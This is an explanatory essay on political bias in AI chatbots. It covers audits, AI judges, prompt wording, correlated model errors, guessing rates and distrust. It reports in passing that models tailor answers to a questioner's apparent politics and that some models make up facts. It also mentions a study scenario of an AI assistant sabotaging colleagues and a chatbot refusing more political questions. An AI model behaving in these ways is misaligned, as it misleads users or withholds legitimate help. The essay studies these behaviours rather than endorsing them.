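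Questionnaires force a model to take a position, which it might not do in conversation. A paired-prompt audit makes matching requests on behalf of two sides and compares the help that each receives. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wrote 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, asking for things like persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether each pair of replies was equally thorough and helpful. These were the scores for even-handedness in November 2025:

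| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic ranked two competitors above its own models, which makes it harder to accuse the company of rigging the test. But it ran Claude with a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, so Claude's lead over GPT-5 may partly reflect the prompt. The results also depend on how the grader judges fairness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded some of the replies instead, the result for Llama 4 changed most. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed even though one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

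Auditors can also let a model answer freely and score what it writes. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics to measure five kinds of bias, including personal opinions and lopsided coverage. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. In October 2025 it reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) combined four methods, one of which compared models' wording with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Most chatbots leaned left under each method.

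Large audits usually rely on AI judges, which may be politically biased themselves. *PoliticsBench* tested eight models on role-played political dilemmas and had three AI judges score the replies from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Claude was both a judge and one of the models tested. Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much that this could be due to chance. The judges gave 15.5 to a reply that was meant to be balanced. Relative to that score, Claude's average of 25 is only about nine points to the left, and Grok's is about 23 to the right. When Sakhawat and colleagues asked models to label about 1,000 news articles, the models also often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. If AI judges generally rate centrist text as left-leaning, audits that use them will exaggerate chatbots' left-wing lean.

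Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges, and says that AI judges often disagree with the public about which answers are slanted. Anthropic found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades for even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. This shows that AI judges agree with each other, but they could all be wrong in the same way.

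### How much the wording matters

Researchers have known since ChatGPT's first year that a small change to a prompt can change the political result. In 2023 an academic paper reported that ChatGPT agreed with Democrats the vast majority of the time. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* pointed out that the researchers had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. When the critics put the paper's 62 questions directly to ChatGPT's actual models, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and GPT-3.5 on 33. When they made the models pick from a list of options, both gave a direct answer about 80% of the time. Another critic, Colin Fraser, found that the model mostly agreed with Republicans if he reversed the order in which the paper's prompt asked about the average Democrat and the average Republican.

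The same argument came up again in June 2026, when *The Washington Post* tested six chatbots. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70%. The *Post* found Google's Gemini largely unbiased. But the *Post* had told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words, at a 14-year-old's reading level, and not to give "the essay" a title.

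A replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, removed these conditions in turn. It also dropped questions that didn't divide the parties, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, since most Republicans would reject the supposedly right-wing answer. These are the shares of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
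| --- | --- | --- |
| The *Post*'s own test | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions, divisive questions only | 15.8% | 0% |

A thirty-word answer has little space for a second view, and the word "essay" may suggest that the answer should argue for one side. The replication's author worried that the *Post*'s figures would help Donald Trump pressure AI companies. That was a reason to want lower figures, but the author published the code and data for others to check.

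The lean persisted under the gentlest conditions. On a stricter measure that counted any preference for the left's arguments, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the divisive questions leaned left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. So GPT-5.5 usually presented both sides and then favoured one. Readers would call it mostly balanced if they checked only whether both sides appear, but left-leaning if they looked at the conclusion.

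A model's measured slant also depends on the information it has about the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers moved sharply to the right when the questioner identified as conservative. They also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. With no information about the questioner, the models chose the option Democrats prefer 75% of the time. When asked to describe this person, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how models tailor their answers to the auditor's apparent preferences.

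That explanation has limits. In their own figures, the answers moved right less than a tenth as much when the questioner claimed to be an ordinary American or a retiree as when the questioner claimed to be a conservative. People who say nothing about their politics will therefore probably get answers with much the same lean as an auditor does.

### Where perceptions and audits agree

People and audits mostly agree that chatbots lean left by default on American political questions. They agree much less about which chatbots lean most:

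| Measure | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's ratings, May 2025 | o3: left on 27 of 30 topics | Gemini 2.5 Pro: left on 6, right on 3 | Second most left-leaning company | Fox Business, Harrison |
| Even-handedness on paired prompts, November 2025 | GPT-5: 89% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Grok 4: 96% | Anthropic |
| Political Compass, April 2026 | GPT-5: 1.1 left of centre, out of 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.2 left of centre, out of 2 | Not tested | Törnberg and Schimmel |
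| Role-play, 2026 | 29 left of centre, out of 100 | 28 left of centre, out of 100 | 8 right of centre, out of 100 | *PoliticsBench* |

Google's models look balanced to readers and treat paired requests evenly, but on the Political Compass Gemini 2.5 Flash tied with DeepSeek-R1 as the furthest left of six models. These results come from different versions of Gemini, but the contrast makes sense because a model can present both sides fairly in an open-ended answer and still choose the left-wing option when it has to pick one. A user would see little slant in such a model's overview of the abortion debate, but could see a lot if they asked it to pick a policy.

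Grok's position is harder to determine. People saw it as the most left-wing model in late summer 2025, after Musk's company had rewritten its prompts to push it to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found little change overall, with Grok the one clear exception. Results for Grok from different months may therefore reflect quite different behavior.

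Even when users and audits agree that a model leans one way, that doesn't show that anyone intended it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that they had measured how users see the models and had not studied companies' motives. Some of the best evidence against intent comes from companies that wanted the opposite lean. The right-wing social network Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, on conservative principles, yet in the *Post*'s test Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The test's short word limit may have exaggerated that figure.

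Several unplanned causes of the slant are plausible. The replication's author suggests that models learn to defer to experts and mainstream journalism, that they serve users in countries where even conservatives support public healthcare, and that training them to avoid racist abuse also steers them away from ordinary conservative views found on the same websites. Developers' own politics may also contribute by creating blind spots. These are informed guesses, and none of the audits' results can rule out a deliberate policy instead.

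A political lean in a chatbot's answer doesn't show that the answer is false. For example, there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do economic harm. Many Republicans used to cite that evidence, but a chatbot that repeats it today may score as left-wing, even if its answer hasn't changed. An answer can also seem neutral to everyone and still be wrong. Users who want to know whether to believe a particular claim therefore have to check the claim itself.

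### What would count as neutral

Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition or measure. Much of the dispute is about what a chatbot should do when people disagree.

AI Snake Oil argues that a mainstream chatbot could reasonably decline to give opinions on most political questions. Declining would make it less likely to nudge millions of people in one direction (some research suggests that chatbots can shift people's views on policy). But it could still slant an explanation through what it includes. And if it avoids every subject that has become political, it can't tell a parent whether a vaccine works.

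Anthropic wants Claude to engage with political questions and describe each side's views in terms its supporters would accept. The company asks Claude for several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone at the company has to decide where consensus exists. Too much balance can be absurd, as in February 2024, when a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had done more harm to society and it replied that this was for each individual to decide.

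Hall would base a chatbot's default position partly on how ordinary Americans rate its answers. In the late-summer study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers highest for quality when those answers were rated as unslanted, though people may also be quicker to call an answer slanted if they already think it is bad. But public opinion can be wrong. A chatbot tuned to the average American voter of 1850 would have presented slavery as a question with two reasonable sides. Hall accepts that neutrality can favour the status quo, and that some facts and principles should outweigh perceived slant. Opinion also varies by place, so an answer about healthcare that seems moderate in Copenhagen may seem left-wing in Houston.

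Companies could instead offer chatbots with openly different politics and let people choose. No single company would then dictate values to everyone, but Hall worries that people would hear only what they already believe. Arya's results suggest that the chatbots' actual politics may also differ from what the companies advertise.

Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms, says in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that companies should be clear about the values they build into their chatbots, including values unrelated to party politics, so that people know what they are using. Users could then check whether a chatbot does what its maker says it should, even if they would have chosen different values.

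## When one system's failure is held against all AI

Someone who reads about Gemini's images or Grok's instructions still has to decide what to think of the chatbots that weren't in the news. They may overgeneralise, applying a lesson from one system or task to others more than their similarity justifies, or they may not generalise enough. Equal distrust of every chatbot has poor resolution and low specificity, but that is a fault only if the chatbots differ.

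The best evidence on how far failures spread comes from research on government software. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. Each group then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for Kentucky, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a sample matched to the US population and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

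These ratings don't show how much the story changed anyone's mind, because every participant read about a failure first. People may already expect more mistakes from algorithms. In a later study, Longoni and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling everyone that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate. The gap remained, at 5.44 versus 4.77.

They trace it to a belief that algorithms are all much the same. Participants rated the algorithms that do such work as more alike (5.60 out of 7) than the people who do it (4.46), and this perceived sameness statistically explained most of the gap. People who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised from the failure as much as people who did badly.

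If perceived sameness is the cause, telling people that systems differ should help. In a third study, with 403 participants, some read that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms "share very few similarities". They rated the second algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among people who hadn't read this. The ratings for a second person were 4.39 and 4.45, so the message nearly closed the gap between algorithms and people. But it came close to telling participants what to conclude. It would presumably have worked just as well if it had been false, so such a message improves calibration only where the systems do differ.

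In another of the studies, people who had read about an algorithm's failure in Michigan said they would be less likely to claim disability benefits from their own state if it used an algorithm, even if they needed the money. The answers were hypothetical, but anyone who acted on them would lose income because of a fault in another state's software.

How people describe a failure may also affect how far they generalize from it. In a supplementary study, participants expected a second algorithm to repeat the first one's failure (5.14) more than they expected a second brand to repeat the first brand's (4.21). If that holds for chatbots, a headline about "AI bias" would hurt a company's rivals more than a headline naming the company would.

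All these failures were clear mistakes, such as a false accusation of fraud. Longoni and colleagues leave open what happens when people disagree about whether a decision was wrong, as they usually do with political slant.

### From one assistant to all AIs

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied wrongdoing instead of mistakes. In their first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. (One passage of the paper gives 727, but the four groups add up to 720.) In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on the company's computers to have an excuse for falling behind, which got colleagues into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job.

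After reading about an assistant's misconduct, participants judged its whole group to be less moral. They rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the group was to do various bad things. Chatbot assistants scored 2.74 after a harmless story and 3.93 after the story about misconduct, while human assistants scored 2.67 and 3.49. The two increases did not differ reliably, so this experiment did not find that misconduct counted more against AI than against humans.

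In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant now had a name, Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". Ezal's misconduct raised the score for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, but the score for all humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15, when Ezal was a human.

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, but they did not test that explanation. They also changed three things at once between the experiments, any of which could have affected the results: the assistant had a name, the groups were much broader, and every participant rated both groups.

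The scores suggest that participants' prior expectations could also explain the result. Participants already expected a fair amount of bad behaviour from humans, so one more bad human gave them little reason to change their view. They expected less bad behaviour from AIs, so a bad AI gave them more reason to change it. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, they thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong than humans in general, so "double standard" is a strong term for the result.

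### What the inference requires

The participants in both sets of experiments seem to have reasoned roughly like this:

1. System A failed.
2. System B resembles A in whatever caused the failure.
3. So B is likelier to fail than it seemed before.

It is reasonable to infer from chatbot A's failure that a similar chatbot, B, is more likely to fail. People reason the same way when they avoid a second restaurant in a chain that once made them ill. But each step of the argument can go wrong. The accusation against A may be false. B may resemble A only in ways unrelated to the failure, since two chatbots can have similar chat windows and the same cheerful manner but different system prompts. To judge whether the resemblance is relevant, a user needs to know what caused the failure, which is often the hardest part of an accusation for outsiders to establish. Even if the argument holds, B may still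 be fairly safe, because a failure can be more likely than the user previously thought and still be unlikely.

How much likelier depends on the chance that B shares the cause:

chance that B is skewed = (chance that B shares the cause × chance of skew if it does) + (chance that B doesn't share it × chance of skew if it doesn't)

Neither set of experiments measured how alike the systems are. Longoni and colleagues say that the belief in sameness is "not necessarily grounded in practice", because government agencies either build their own systems or hire various contractors. This is plausible, but they did not compare real systems. If Arkansas and Kentucky had bought the same program, people would have good reason to expect the same fault in both, and less reason to expect two clerks to share a bad habit. So a gap between ratings of AI and ratings of humans doesn't by itself prove that people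 are too hard on AI. They could instead be too easy on the second clerk, who may have had the same poor training as the first. Whether people are too hard on chatbots in this way depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Where language models fail alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

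Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often than others. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A user judging by brand would have taken them for independent sources. Someone who checks one chatbot's answer by asking another may therefore get the same mistake twice.

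Researchers dispute how much of this agreement reflects a common bias, and Nikhil Garg, a co-author of that paper, also co-wrote the main challenge to it. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that models may agree just because some questions are hard. Plenty of people think Sydney is the capital of Australia without having copied each other. Jo and colleagues estimated how difficult each question was and how tempting each wrong option was, then looked for agreement beyond what these factors would produce. After this adjustment, much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

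But their method can also hide a real resemblance. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the models hardly seemed related. The correlation appeared when they added other companies' models. If every model in a sample makes the same mistake, the calculation treats the question as hard. Jo and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the baseline and the models sampled, and that they can't yet say which reading is correct.

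The dispute over why chatbots agree doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know whether a second chatbot will repeat the first one's mistake on the same question. The raw agreement is enough for that, and it is high. The reason matters if the user wants to predict the second chatbot's answers on other subjects, because a shared lean will show up there too, while models that only fail on the same hard questions may have nothing else in common.

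Correlations in forecasting are even harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It lists overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning and similar design as possible causes. However, it calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without any common bias.

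*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) comes closer to showing a shared skew. It tested models from four companies on the features of writing systems, such as whether a script records sounds and which direction it is written in, and compared their mistakes with those a model would make by guessing from how common each feature is. The models distorted the features in the same way. The paper argues that web text is the likely source because it is nearly the only thing the four have in common. That inference is reasonable, though fine-tuning may be more similar across companies than the paper assumes.

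Political slant may have a similar origin. Most models lean left on political questionnaires, and the training text that researchers have examined also leans left, but nobody has yet shown that the text explains the models' slant.

### Where current chatbots differ

Models can share many mistakes and still differ greatly in how often they guess when they don't know something. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. Its guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence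 Index* (2026).

A model that answers more questions correctly may also get more wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with about 59% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46 to Gemini's 54. These figures imply that Claude got about 22% of the questions wrong and Gemini about 5%. Gemini left many more unanswered.

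These differences are fairly new. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed guessing on the industry's usual tests, which didn't penalize wrong answers and so gave companies a reason to make their models attempt every question. On Artificial Analysis's own difficult questions, all but three models were more likely to make something up than to answer correctly. A user who caught one chatbot inventing facts then would have been right to suspect nearly all of them. A year later, the same suspicion fits some models much better than others. Even one company's models can differ a lot. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured rates of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

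Chatbots also differed in how accurately they answered questions about voting arrangements. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots done for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of all their answers were wrong or out of date. Claude was wrong about a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged 7–8%. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been switched off because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

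A chatbot's record on one task is a poor guide to its record on another. OpenAI's models had high guessing rates, but ChatGPT did better than average on voting.

On some subjects, though, it is fair to doubt all the main chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This figure combines the four chatbots, so it doesn't show which is more accurate, but it is high enough to justify checking any chatbot's answers about elections.

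### An owner's instruction and a common source

The same bad answer can say a lot about other chatbots or almost nothing, depending on what caused it:

| Cause of the skew | Other systems likely to share it |
| --- | --- |
| An owner's instruction in a system prompt | The same company's products that use that prompt |
| A bug in the software that runs a model | Products that run on the same software |
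| One-sided pages that AI search tools can read | Chatbots that search the same web |
| Training that rewards answers people like | Chatbots from most companies |
| Common training text | Most large language models |

The instruction that protected Musk and Trump was in Grok's system prompt, and no other company's chatbot received it. Suppose a user thinks that a rival has a 10% chance of a similar skew if it doesn't share the cause, an 80% chance if it does, and a 2% chance of sharing it. The formula above then gives about an 11% chance that the rival is skewed, hardly more than before. The episode does show that an owner can steer a chatbot and may try to, but most people who follow AI already knew that any company can write a system prompt. The episode is much better evidence about xAI's own later models, at least those that run with such prompts.

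Now suppose the skew came from widely used training text, and the rival has a 90% chance of having learned from much the same material. With the other figures unchanged, the rival has a 73% chance of being skewed. In this case, a user would be wrong to distrust only the chatbot in the news, and switching to a competitor would do little good. Gab's Arya, which leaned left against its maker's wishes, may be an example. The figure isn't 100% because fine-tuning can weaken or remove what a model picked up from the text.

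Most people who see a screenshot don't know the cause. If a user thinks these two explanations are equally likely, the chance that the rival is skewed is the average of the two results, or about 42%. That is high enough to take seriously but doesn't justify assuming the rival is skewed. A chatbot user can test the rival directly, which participants in the benefits studies couldn't do. Suppose the test is a set of matching requests that a skewed chatbot would pass 20% of the time and a fair one 95%. If the rival passes, the chance that it is skewed falls from 42% to about 13%. If it fails, the chance rises to about 92%. A modest test of the rival can therefore outweigh most of what a user could infer from another company's scandal.

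### When good experiences spread too far

People can also trust a chatbot because a different one served them well. Neither Longoni and colleagues nor Manoli and colleagues tested whether one AI's good conduct improves people's opinion of others. Manoli and colleagues do, however, cite research on humans in which friendly contact with one member of another group often improves people's opinion of the whole group.

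Suppose two chatbots each know the answers to 50 of 100 obscure questions. The first guesses on 4% of the other 50, as Gemini 4 Argon does, and so gives 50 right answers and two wrong ones. Its user learns that its answers are right 96% of the time. The second guesses on 59%, as GPT-6.2 Astra does, and gives 50 right answers and about 30 wrong ones, so its answers are right only 63% of the time. A person who moved from the first to the second and kept the same habits would trust its answers far too much, even though both chatbots know the same number of facts.

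People can also trust a chatbot too much on one task because it did well on another. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, which covers skills such as science and coding. An earlier version was wrong about voting arrangements a third of the time in the October test, but a programmer impressed by Claude's code might reasonably expect it to know the deadline for a postal vote.

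If people do generalise more from failures than from successes, that may be partly rational. Suppose a user is unsure whether a chatbot gets 10% or 30% of its answers wrong. A wrong answer is three times as likely if the rate is 30%, while a right answer is only about 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 10%, so it should take four or five right answers to make up for one wrong answer. But this assumes the user notices wrong answers. Someone who rarely checks will count many of them as right, and so will think too well of the chatbot and expect too much of the next one.

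Trust probably spreads most easily from one version of a chatbot to the next, because the name and the chat window stay the same. The fall in the guessing rate from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra worked in users' favour. If the rate had risen from 51% to 92% instead, many users would still have trusted the new model as much as the old one.

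## How distrust can be exploited

Distrust of chatbots can spread too far without anyone intending it, but some people benefit when it does. A politician can dismiss an unwelcome answer as biased, and a company can market its own chatbot as the unbiased alternative. Distrust is exploitable if someone can increase it, or direct it at a new target, without changing the system's behavior or giving real evidence about that behavior.

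Suppose trust in a chatbot falls after a competitor publishes an audit of 500 matching prompts. This distrust doesn't fit the definition, even though the competitor had a selfish motive, because users learned something about the chatbot's answers. It would fit if trust fell just as far after the competitor circulated a photo of the chatbot company's chief executive beside an unpopular politician, since the photo reveals almost nothing about the answers.

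Most accusations contain some evidence, so the test usually compares how far people's trust moved with how far the evidence should have moved it. In the earlier example, a viral screenshot should have raised a user's belief in deliberate slant from 20% to about 22%. If a commentator's post about the screenshot raises it to 60%, nearly all of the increase is exploitable, even if the commentator is sincere. But people will disagree about what numbers to put on the evidence. An easier test is to give two groups opposite warnings about the same chatbot. If each group believes its warning, at least one of them has moved away from the truth.

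### Two opposite warnings about ChatGPT

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report an experiment of this kind in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In December 2025 and early January 2026, they asked US adults about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. The 2,144 people in the final sample each held at least one of the six beliefs and discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

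Before the conversation, each person saw one of four things, chosen at random:

- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- A second group read a general reminder that no AI system is perfectly neutral.
- The light warning suggested that ChatGPT might lean towards the party the person opposed, because of its training data. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media and academic sources, and Democrats about right-leaning material from cable news and X.
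- The strong warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photo of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photo of Altman with Trump.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, by 0.93 after the light warning, and by 0.86 after the strong one. The light warning therefore cut persuasion by 23% (95% interval 9% to 35%) and the strong warning by 28% (16% to 40%). In the control group, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. The general reminder had no detectable effect.

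DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign in the transcripts that people stopped making an effort or brushed the arguments aside, two reactions they had thought possible. People who saw the strong warning wrote more than the control group and argued more, according to an AI model that compared the transcripts in pairs. They also rated ChatGPT 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use it to challenge their opinions again. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations.

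The warnings worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, and made both more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. A model can lean different ways on different topics, but it can't lean both left and right overall, so at least one party's new suspicion was mistaken. The warnings created that suspicion without any change to the model, which is good evidence that some distrust of chatbots can be exploited. The effect was limited, though, since even the strong warning left 72% of the persuasion intact.

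The facts about Altman were all true, but the researchers chose which ones each party saw. These facts may have added nothing, because the results for the light and strong warnings were too close to tell apart. The study also covered only one short conversation with one model and measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so the effect could fade in a week or grow with repetition.

### When suspicion helps

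In this experiment, suspicion seemed harmful because it left people with beliefs that economists reject. But a chatbot can also argue for something false. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites a preliminary study in which language models increased belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as they reduced it. Someone talking to such a chatbot would be better off with a warning that made them harder to persuade.

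Some suspicion was also justified in the experiment. ChatGPT had instructions to choose its arguments and tone "to maximize persuasiveness", and the researchers told people this only at the end. People therefore had a good reason to be suspicious, though it wasn't the one the warnings gave. The warning to Republicans may also have been partly true, since most audits find a left-leaning default. The warning to Democrats is harder to defend as a description of ChatGPT's overall lean. One of the six beliefs was that the government should cut spending when it is short of money, as a household must. This is partly a view about what governments ought to do, so keeping it isn't simply an error.

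To separate useful suspicion from harmful suspicion, an experiment would have to vary whether the chatbot argues for something true or false, as well as whether people see a warning. Some of the warnings would need to be accurate and others inaccurate. Here are some invented results for such an experiment. A good outcome means that a person accepts a true claim or resists a false one:

| | Persuaded by true claims | Persuaded by false claims | Good outcomes if half the claims are true | Good outcomes if 90% are true |
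| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 60% | 50% | 55% | 59% |
| Discerning suspicion | 54% | 20% | 67% | 57% |
| Blanket suspicion | 43% | 36% | 54% | 45% |

Blanket suspicion here cuts persuasion by both true and false claims by 28%. It does slightly worse than no warning when half the claims are true, and much worse when 90% are. Even discerning suspicion does slightly worse than no warning with the more truthful chatbot, because people reject more true claims than false ones. Discerning suspicion could still be worthwhile if false claims did more damage. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured only the equivalent of the first column, so their results can't show whether they produced blanket or discerning suspicion.

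The study by He and colleagues comes closer, because its chatbots were sometimes wrong. In two experiments, 705 Americans used chatbots to check political headlines. One bot had instructions to take a left-wing view and searched outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*, while the other took a right-wing view and searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. When a bot correctly called a headline true, trust in it rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much (0.96 and 1.02 points).

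People mostly followed the bots regardless of the bots' politics. In the first experiment, a true headline gained less trust when both it and the bot seemed far from the person's own views, but false headlines showed no such effect. Political suspicion therefore seems to have made people less receptive to some true information, with little sign that it protected them from false information. However, the bots judged at least 80% of headlines correctly, which left few mistakes to study, and the main analysis did not test whether people were more likely to resist mistakes made by an opposing bot.

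### Politicians and the order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order restricting which language models US government agencies can buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

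The order cites three anecdotes and no audit to support its case. In one, an unnamed model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the US Founding Fathers, which sounds like the Gemini images of February 2024. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. In the third, a model asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The anecdotes are evidence about particular models, and Google's account of Gemini partly supports the order's claim about the cause. But by July 2025 the Gemini images were 17 months old, and they were weak grounds for suspecting other companies' models.

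The order is also lopsided, since the only ideology it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. At the signing, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). Listeners could learn from that remark whom to distrust, but not how a model answers.

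Officials have since made the rules more neutral in places. The White House budget office's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) repeats the ban on "ideological dogmas" but omits the order's example of diversity policies. In October 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". It asks instead for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The Pentagon stayed closer to the order. Its memo from the same month gives its buyers standard wording to enforce the order's principles, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

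An accusation of political bias can also have little to do with a chatbot's answers. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of press reports, describes how Trump called Anthropic a radical left, "woke" company because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions. That refusal is not evidence that Claude slants its answers on topics such as taxes. DiGiuseppe and Robison mention a similar case among left-wing organisers, a "QuitGPT" campaign that they link to political donations by AI companies and their executives.

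The evidence that politicians' accusations change trust is only indirect. The experiment shows that a short message can change trust, but researchers wrote that message and showed it to people just before they used ChatGPT. No study seems to have measured trust before and after the order. Republicans in the control group were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. They may have got this idea from talk of "woke AI" or from noticing a real lean.

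### Pressure on developers and rival chatbots

Distrust can also give politicians and owners leverage over what a chatbot says. If a company changes its chatbot's answers to placate someone who accuses it of bias, the chatbot may become less trustworthy for everyone else. So far there is little evidence that outside pressure has moved the main chatbots to the right. In Brookings's quizzes, only Grok had clearly shifted, and the pressure on it came from its owner.

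The quizzes could have missed other kinds of change. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused political questions far more often than the previous version. Brookings did not establish why, but a company that expects complaints about any answer may find refusal the safest choice. A chatbot could also adapt to each user. Timoneda found that Grok accommodated conservative users and gave liberals centrist answers, a difference that a quiz from an anonymous tester would not detect.

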